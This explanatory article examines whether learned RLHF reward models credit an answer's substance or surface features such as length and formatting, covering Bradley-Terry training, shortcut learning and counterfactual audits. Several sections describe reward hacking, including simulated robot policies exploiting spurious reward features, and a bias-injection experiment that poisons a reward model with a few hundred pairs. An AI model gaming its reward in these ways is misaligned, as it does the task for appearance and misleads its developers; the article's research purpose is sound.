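# Whether learned reward signals credit what makes an outcome good or only its surface features

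## What a reward signal is and what it means to credit a feature

In reinforcement learning, a reward signal is a number that rates how good a piece of behaviour was. A training procedure uses it to change the system so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. In a video game, the number can be the score. Most chatbot tasks have no such score, because nobody has written down a formula for a helpful explanation or a faithful summary. Developers therefore often train a second neural network to supply the number, using people's judgements of answers as examples. The number may depend on what makes an answer good, or on features that usually accompany good answers, such as length and tidy formatting.

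For example, suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. One answer is "No. 91 = 7 × 13." The other has a heading, a bulleted list showing that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, and a closing line in bold stating that 91 is prime. A hurried reader could easily pick the second answer, which is wrong because its list, though accurate, stops before 7.

### Training on human feedback

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. It is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, and training changes these probabilities. When asked about 91, for example, a policy might give the plain answer with probability 0.3, the long one with probability 0.2, and other wordings with the remaining 0.5.

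Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began with simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of every sort and became the standard description of the method. The team began with GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text from the internet. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which of two outputs a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts,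 and the reward model scored each answer in place of the contractors. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

The policy does not receive the bare score. Both teams subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the policy as it stood before the last step:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the current policy, π₀ the earlier one, and β a weight the developer chooses. An answer that the policy has become ten times more likely to give loses about 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the scores are less trustworthy for text further from that training data.

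Human preference labels deserve only limited trust. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on which contractor gave it.

### From an answer to a score

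A standard reward model is a pretrained language model with a different last layer. The network reads the prompt and the answer together as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In an ordinary language model, the last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a small "linear head" replaces that layer, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

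Because the model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, the same answer can get different scores for different questions. Everything in the text that affects the score, including the factorisation and the bold type, goes into a single sum, with no separate term for correctness.

The contractors supply choices between answers and the network produces scores, so training needs a rule connecting the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

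P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the plain correct answer 0.4 and the long wrong answer 1.6. The difference is −1.2, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23. The model in effect predicts that a contractor will choose the correct answer about 23% of the time.

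In this example, a contractor does choose it. The training loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, here −log 0.23, or roughly 1.46. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. If the scores had been 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the predicted probability would have been 0.69 and the loss 0.37.

Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 5.4 and 6.6 would give the same 23%, so a score of 1.6 means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The label also doesn't record why a contractor preferred an answer. A contractor who picked the plain answer for its arithmetic and one who picked it for its brevity would have submitted identical data, which is one reason training has trouble separating features that usually occur together.

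### Substance, surface features and proxies

The substance of an outcome is the set of features that make it good by the standard in question. For the question about 91, the substance is the verdict "not prime" and whatever supports it. A surface feature is one that can change while the substance stays the same, such as the heading, the bullets or the bold type.

A group mostly at Google DeepMind put the division into formal terms. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, distinguish the "causal attributes" of an answer, for example factuality and relevance, from its "spurious attributes", for example length and formatting. They assume that the true reward is a function of the question and the causal attributes alone:

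R* = f(Q, C(A))

where Q is the question and C(A) the causal attributes of answer A. Someone who already knows the question and those attributes would learn nothing more about the answer's quality from its length. They further assume that this relation would survive a change of labellers or of the system writing the answers, while the link between length and quality might not. Their causal attributes are few. The spurious ones are many and largely unknown, so a developer cannot hope to list them all and correct for each.

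Whether length is part of the substance or only a surface feature depends on the request. If the user asks for a one-word reply about 91, length is part of the substance. If the user is a teacher who wants a worked demonstration for a class, the three-word factorisation really is too short. For summaries, the right length depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage. Stiennon and colleagues found that their policies had learned to write longer summaries than the human-written references. When they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries fell by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. Those five points could reflect a bias towards length or a real gain in coverage, and one can't tell which from the figure alone.

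A proxy is something measured in place of what we want, and the two usually but not always agree. Before reward models became common, researchers often scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between a summary and a human reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50%, the same as chance, when the summaries came from models trained on human feedback. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that systems trained directly against word-overlap measures had sometimes produced text that scored well and read badly. Scoring highly on a reward while doing badly at what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A learned reward model is also a proxy, though a much better one than ROUGE.

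A spurious correlate is a feature that tends to accompany quality in the training data but doesn't contribute to it. Bold type is a surface feature of any answer about 91, but it is a spurious correlate only in a dataset where the better answers contain more of it.

### Discrimination and credit

People who ask whether a reward "picks up on" correctness may mean either of two things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

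Discrimination is whether the score changes when a given feature of the outcome changes. To measure it for bold type, an experimenter can add bold to an answer and subtract the old score from the new one. Credit is how much training on the score increases the feature's frequency, which an experimenter can measure by counting how often the policy uses bold before and after training. Measuring discrimination requires only the reward model, whereas credit also depends on the policy, the prompts and the training procedure.

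A reward model can rank outputs well and still yield little credit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the spread of its scores over the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Suppose a policy gives the correct and the wrong answer about 91 equally often. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the two correctly, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.1, but the variance is 0.0001 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, averaged over the training prompts. If all prompts looked like this one, this lower bound would be nearly twelve times higher for the first pair of scores. Developers usually rescale scores, so in practice the gap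 matters relative to the reward model's general spread. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can produce slower real improvement than an almost completely inaccurate one. Its experiments, on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the general point that accuracy alone does not predict how well training will go.

The answers the policy tends to produce matter for the same reason. If all its likely answers wrongly label 91 as prime and differ only in layout, their scores can differ only because of layout. The reward model might score a correct answer far higher, but the policy is unlikely to produce one.

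Credit can also spread beyond the setting in which a reward signal discriminates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors partly to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same task without them. Over training, the words became more frequent with the Nerdy prompt and, by nearly the same proportion, without it, although the developers had applied the reward only with the prompt. An audit of the reward would have located the preference only in the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's outputs as later training data helped spread the habit. The 76.2% figure is not a clean measure of discrimination, because outputs containing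 these words were probably also more playful in other ways, which the signal was meant to reward.

### Two tests

A clean measure needs a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The original answers about 91 don't form such a pair because they differ in both correctness and layout. Adding a long, formatted answer that is correct and a plain one that is wrong ("Yes, 91 is prime.") lets us compare answers that differ in only one of the two. The scores below are invented and include the 0.4 and 1.6 from earlier.

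| | Plain | Long and formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | 1.6 |

The first test compares scores along a row, where only the surface changes. The score should stay the same, but it rises by 1.7. The second test compares scores down a column, where only the substance changes. The score should fall when the answer becomes wrong, and it falls by 0.5, so this reward model does detect the error. With layout equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct answer a 62% chance of being preferred. But layout affects the score more than three times as much as correctness does, so the wrong answer scores higher in the original pair.

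Passing one test therefore guarantees little about the other. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass the first test perfectly but provide no signal for training a policy. The size of each score change matters as well as its sign, because the sizes determine whether a change in surface features can outweigh a change in substance.

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of such checks and found that their larger reward model was highly sensitive to who did what to whom but also biased towards length. It scored an accurate summary above a copy with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time. When a labeller's edit improved a summary but also shortened it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

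The pairs are harder to build than they look in the table. A longer correct answer about 91 that also shows the trial divisions has more content as well as more length, and a teacher would be right to score it higher. Srivastava and colleagues consider perfect counterfactual texts unattainable and have a language model write approximations, instructing it to change one attribute and leave the others mostly unchanged. *RATE* (2024), a method for auditing reward models, also uses rewritten answers to estimate an attribute's causal effect on the reward. Both tests measure discrimination, but measuring credit still requires training a policy and counting how often the attribute appears in its answers.

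These learned rewards all differ from a fixed trigger, which is a detector whose firing condition is set before learning begins and does not change with feedback on particular outcomes. Examples include an animal's innate response to sugar and a program that checks whether an answer about 91 is correct.

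## What a reward model can learn from comparisons

Ordinary training can produce a reward model that scores bold type highly without any developer intending it, even if every contractor labels carefully and cares only about correctness. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any method that fits scores to comparisons. The rest is that neural networks learn some features more easily than others.

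### What the labels leave open

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits (log₂ 362,880), or roughly half a bit per pair. Disagreement between contractors lowers the limit further. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a right label and contractors miss it independently and equally often, each contractor is right about 84% of the time and one label carries at most 0.36 bits.

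None of this information shows which feature of the winning answer mattered. Suppose every training pair about the number 91 sets a correct, formatted answer against a wrong, plain one, and contractors choose the correct answer 88% of the time. The reward model adds some amount to the score for correctness and some for formatting. The training pairs determine only the sum of these amounts, which must be about 2.

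| Added for correctness | Added for formatting | Predicted win rate of the correct answer in training pairs | Predicted win rate of a plain correct answer over a formatted wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward models fit the training data equally well, but they make different predictions about the pair in the last column. The two amounts are not identifiable from these comparisons, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

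In real data the features go together less perfectly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the length and formatting of preferred and rejected answers in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. These differences could arise because voters like formatting for its own sake or because better answers contain more of it.

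When correctness and formatting are imperfectly correlated, more data can separate their effects, but the number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1. Let r be the correlation, across training pairs, between the difference in correctness and the difference in formatting. A fitting procedure can estimate the effect of formatting alone only from the variation in formatting that correctness does not predict, which is a share 1 − r² of the total. Reaching a given precision therefore takes about 1/(1 − r²) times as many comparisons as it would with uncorrelated features. This factor is 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99. It is exact for linear regression and approximate for a Bradley-Terry model. If each feature simply favours one answer or the other, correctness and formatting favour different answers in only 5% of pairs at r = 0.9 and 0.5% at r = 0.99.

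A developer can search for those rare pairs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to study the problem. In some of them, an agent walks to a goal cell carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If most recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would calm it. The researchers' method picks the recordings whose ranking should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then places each one in a complete ranking. In a world with lava to avoid, policies trained this way earned an average true reward of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training on the same number of comparisons, mostly because fewer training runs ended up rewarding the spurious correlate. The evidence is thin. Each condition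 had five runs, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical support as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks.

### When substance is harder to measure than length

A large and varied set of comparisons would be enough to teach the network to distinguish what makes an outcome good from its surface features if it could measure every feature exactly. It can measure length almost exactly, but it can only estimate, with some error, whether an argument is sound or a claim about 91 is true.

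A linear approximation shows what follows. Suppose the labels depend on substance alone. For each pair of answers, let S be the difference in substance and L the difference in length, both scaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The network has L exactly, but in place of S it has X = S + e, where e is random error with variance v. Training looks for the weights a and b that make aX + bL the best prediction of S. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

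(1 + v)a + ρb = 1

ρa + b = ρ

Their solution is

a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)  and  b = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

With no measurement error (v = 0), substance gets its true weight of 1 and length gets 0. With v = 1, substance gets 0.43 and length gets 0.29. With v = 4, the weights are 0.16 and 0.42, so length counts for more than twice as much as substance, the only thing the labellers cared about. The formulas don't include the number of comparisons, so a larger dataset brings the fitted weights closer to the values for a given v, but no closer to the true weights of 1 and 0.

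Length gets weight because, when the network's estimate of substance is uncertain, a answer's greater length is some evidence that it is better. At v = 1, the fitted weights give a mean squared error of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best rule that ignores length. A developer who compared the two rules on held-out pairs from the same source would choose the one that uses length, which does predict those labels better.

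On new answers whose length is unrelated to their substance, the ranking of the two rules reverses. The error of the rule that uses length rises to 0.59, while the other rule's error stays at 0.50. A policy can break the correlation between length and substance by padding its answers. At v = 1, an answer that loses one unit of substance keeps the same score, on average, if it gains 1.5 units of length. At v = 4, it needs only 0.375 units.

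Social scientists call this problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In one simulated set of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, the analysis using these ratings wrongly found an independent link between ice cream sales and deaths 92% of the time. They also show that larger samples make this false finding more likely, because they are better able to detect the leftover association. Their result concerns whether an analyst declares an effect real, not how large it looks, but the cause is the same as in the reward example.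 They recommend modeling the measurement error explicitly, which is hard to do here because a developer usually has no separate measure of substance to check the network's estimate against.

The example treats the measurement error as fixed, but it varies in a real network. A more capable network may judge substance more accurately, and at v = 0.1 the weights would be 0.88 on substance and 0.06 on length. A reward model's reliance on length should therefore be lower in subjects where the network is better at telling good answers from bad.

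### Shortcut learning

So far we have assumed that the fitting procedure finds the best available weights. Neural networks often learn different weights, which tend to favour features that are easy to extract.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed at chance when the shapes moved. A test set drawn from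 the same source as the training set could not have revealed the shortcut, because all three rules pass it. Geirhos and colleagues add that bigger datasets don't remove such opportunities, since most cows in photographs stand on grass however many photographs one collects.

Which feature a network finds easy depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have used location in this way. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network's state before training also matters. They trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover each feature from the network's internal activity. The classifier always recovered colour much more accurately than shape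 or texture, and shape much more accurately than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of ones and zeros. One half of each string held an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half held a hard feature, which required combining several inputs and matched the label 90% of the time. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one despite predicting the label less reliably.

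*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. As in the length example, even an ideal classifier puts some weight on the weaker of two correlated features, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that as bias. In one set of experiments, the main feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. When the shortcut was available enough, networks could prefer it outright. Purely linear models showed little of this bias, and a theoretical analysis of simplified two-layer networks gave the same contrast.

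These results come mostly from small networks or image classifiers that started from random weights, while a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text. This difference could matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) traces the dominance of easy features in a network's internal activity to two causes: networks learn hard features later, and a hard feature can take more forms inside the network. The gap between easy and hard features disappeared when a network had learned the hard feature beforehand and the analysis counted every input pattern relevant to it. Pretraining may similarly make it easier for a reward model to learn whether an answer is correct. If the language model already represents whether 91 is prime, the reward model can easily use that feature. If the language model doesn't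 represent what makes an answer correct, the reward model will detect bullets and bold type much more easily than an error.

### Simulated robots

The first systematic experiments on this problem in reward learning used simulated robots, for which researchers could specify the true reward and check results against it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated 52,326 comparisons per task from the true reward and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the reward model and another directly on the true reward.

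| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. On the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The bad policy made the robot fold its arm and spin. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data. In nearly every training run of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them shrank as the spoon got closer. The reward model therefore gave more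 reward for a lower signed distance. But that distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. When they removed distractor features (inputs, such as joint speeds, that do not affect the true reward) from the reaching task, policies improved almost in proportion to the number removed. The same change did not help with feeding. The misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on, so removing every irrelevant input would not have stopped the robot from aiming behind the patient's head.

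Noise in the labels also did damage. In the linear example, random label errors alone would leave the weights correct on average and only require more data. But with the networks, several kinds of simulated human error made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

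To test partial observation, the researchers hid the food from the feeding task's reward model, though not from the procedure that produced the labels. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon near the mouth and spilled what was on it. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and on joint angles that didn't matter. This is the measurement-error example at its extreme, with no direct reading of an important part of the substance. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward and not for doing the task. (Human evaluators who see only part of the outcome raise a separate problem.)

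On the scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed, but only as low-level measurements, such as contact position and force, from which scratches were hard to detect. More comparisons, a larger reward model, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

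The reward models here had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and took short lists of robot measurements as input, so the success rates do not measure how often chatbot rewards go wrong. But they show that a reward model can classify nearly all unseen pairs correctly and still reward the wrong thing, and that more data does not reliably fix this problem.

### Injecting a bias with a few hundred pairs

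Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatted answers. From UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers rated by GPT-4, they removed every example containing bold type or lists. They then added a small number of artificial pairs, each made up of a formatted answer and an unformatted copy, with the formatted one always labelled as better. After training reward models based on Llama 3 8B on this mixture, they measured how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that differed only in formatting, counting ties as half. A model with no bias for or against formatting would score 50%.

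| Artificial pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers had about 71,600 pairs available, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. They take the 57.5% in the first row as a sign that deleting examples does not fully remove a bias. But with 200 test pairs, that figure is only about two standard errors from 50%, so chance may explain much of the difference.

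The artificial pairs probably had so much effect because, with every other list deleted, they were the only direct evidence about lists, and because the answers in each pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. Ordinary data usually contains other lists, and its answers differ in more than formatting. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive a reward model is to its data, not how much bias a typical dataset produces. The percentages also give only the direction of each change in score, not its size.

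### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what reward models learn from real human preferences rather than from artificial pairs with a known bias. They used two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100, which gives 57,900 pairs. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has 137,000 pairs of answers, all written by a single chatbot.

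For each dataset, they trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They split the data by user, so each person's judgements were either all in a run's training data or all held out. For each pair, they compared the probability the model gave to the human's choice when it had trained on that pair and when it had not. A large gap means the model got the pair right by memorising it. They then fitted a second model to estimate which features of a pair were associated with good performance in each condition, using 84 measures of each answer, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and the datasets' own records.

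The strength of people's preference for the winning answer was one of the best predictors of a reward model's performance on pairs it had trained on, but a much weaker predictor for unseen pairs. The models had used capacity to memorise easy cases, where one answer was plainly better, without getting much better at recognising new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal model would instead reserve memorisation for close calls.

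The Bradley-Terry loss permits this because it never reaches zero. Widening the reward gap between two correctly ranked answers from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, about as much as moving a narrowly misranked pair from a gap of −0.2 to 0. For PRISM, the training objective also included the strength of people's preferences, which may have encouraged the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the reward model never received that information directly.

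In PRISM, the strongest influence on the reward models was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward models did not have this information, but chatbots differ in style, and the reward models learned to favour some of them. Their order of preference closely matched the human one. This rule is reasonable because better chatbots generally write better answers, but it fails when a weaker chatbot gives the better answer. The reward models did much worse on such pairs if they had not trained on them, and only moderately worse if they had, which suggests that they had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions.

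In the other dataset, the reward models had no differences between chatbots to exploit, and they had to memorise the judgements of users with at most secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in their English or choice of topics. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers treat the result as an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

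Length had much the same effect as chatbot identity. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer and more complex answers, but they relied less on these features in pairs they had trained on. In PRISM, when the models could get a pair right only by memorising it, the preferred answer was often very short, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs in which people preferred an answer that complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a refusal.

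These are associations, and the paper does not claim to identify their cause inside the network. Each estimate for unseen pairs rests on only five runs. To study memorisation, the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although one gave the best accuracy. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorisation. Accuracy on unseen pairs was modest, at 63% for PRISM and 69% for the other dataset.

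The main experiments used a base model with 1 billion parameters. A smaller-scale repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Larger models may well measure substance with less error, which in the linear example would shift weight from length back to substance. Researchers have to run controlled tests on finished reward models to find out how far this has happened.

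## Evidence that reward models respond to surface features

The quickest way to check a finished reward model for length bias is to score a large set of answers and see whether the longer ones score higher, which they usually do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran five public reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard collection of good and bad answers for testing reward models, and found a clear positive correlation between score and length in all five. In a controlled test, they also lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems and compared them with wrong solutions. Four of the five models picked the correct solution less often than before the lengthening.

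### Why a correlation proves little

These two results are compatible, because a correlation over a whole benchmark mixes several effects. Longer answers may be more complete, so a reward model that responded only to completeness would still score them higher. Some questions also call for longer answers, and a reward model may happen to score all the answers to those questions highly. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length using sets of 64 answers to the same prompt. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, it averaged 0.32 across the five models, ignoring sign. Among answers to the same prompt, it averaged 0.10 and was negative for one model.

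The usual way to check whether a reward model responds to a feature is to average the scores of answers that have it and subtract the average score of those that lack it. *RATE* calls this the naive method. A larger dataset does not help, because the method still measures an association rather than the feature's effect. To demonstrate this, the researchers treated a sentiment classifier, which tells positive film reviews from negative ones, as a reward model. Length should hardly affect its output. Across several sets of reviews, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long in steps from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% to zero. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply from set to set, although the classifier stayed the same.

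### Rewriting an answer twice

Comparing the two versions in a counterfactual pair avoids these problems. If y₁ is a version of an answer with the feature and y₀ is a version without it, the effect of the feature on the reward r is the average, over many prompts x, of

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

Real datasets contain only one of the two versions, so *RATE* uses the language model GPT-4o to write the other, with an instruction such as to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o changes other things anyway. For example, it nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever the instruction.

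To fix this, the researchers rewrite the answer twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, or adds it if the original lacked it, and the second reverses that change. They then compare the two rewrites, not the original. If GPT-4o corrects the spelling each time, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

The researchers tested this on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a feature that should have almost no effect on the score. They added misspellings only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review, with 30% of its words misspelled, scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no misspellings, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which began with a vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two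 rewrites suggests it has no effect. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more misspellings, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The paper proves that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions: the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions of GPT-4o's rewriting, and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study.

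The first assumption is harder to satisfy for length, because a model asked for a longer answer may add new content. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding an explanation after each item, and the score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened this longer version, it kept some of the explanation, and the result scored 0.163. With the double comparison, the estimated gain from length is therefore 0.010, instead of the 0.040 that a single comparison would give. Part of this reduction properly corrects for GPT-4o's tidier prose, but part may arise because the second rewrite still contained material that the original lacked.

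The researchers drew that example and seven others at random to illustrate how they rewrote texts to change their length. The longer text scored higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, but in only five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites. Eight examples are too few to estimate the size of an effect, but on the full datasets the naive method also gave much larger effects for length than the double-rewrite method did for several leading reward models. The researchers conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared a popular reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates suggested that the successor had improved less on length than the naive estimates implied, and that it might have begun to penalise complexity.

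### Comparing reward models with human voters

People may also like a feature that raises a reward model's score, so the higher score alone does not show that the model is wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human votes on the same pairs they gave to the reward models. They studied five features common in chatbot text: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used the double-rewrite method to produce one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less.

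The researchers used different questions for different features. For length, structure and jargon, they sampled real queries from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions that expressed one, such as a question asking whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used technical questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific.

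The study tested four reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. It also tested three commercial chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judges, which read both answers and name the better one. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. The study excluded pairs with a tie or a three-way split, which left between 85 and 98 pairs per feature.

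The paper uses two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. An ideal model would have a miscalibration rate of zero and the same skew rate as people, which need not be 50%.

People and a reward model can have the same skew rate and still disagree. If each chooses the longer answer in six pairs out of ten, they may choose it in the same six pairs, so that miscalibration is zero. They may also both choose it in only two pairs and disagree on the other eight.

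| Feature | Share of pairs in which reward models favoured the version with more of it | Share in which human majorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Just under the human rate | About 50% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across the five features. Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for sycophancy, and lowest for structure, at 12.6%.

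Some of these figures mean less than they seem to, because unrelated choices would also agree fairly often. If people and reward models each picked the list 89.5% of the time but chose their exceptions independently, they would disagree on only about 19% of pairs. The 12.6% disagreement for structure is only a little lower. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement on about 48% of pairs, and the reward models did slightly worse. They chose jargon a little less than half the time, so they failed to penalise something that people clearly disliked, but didn't favour it overall.

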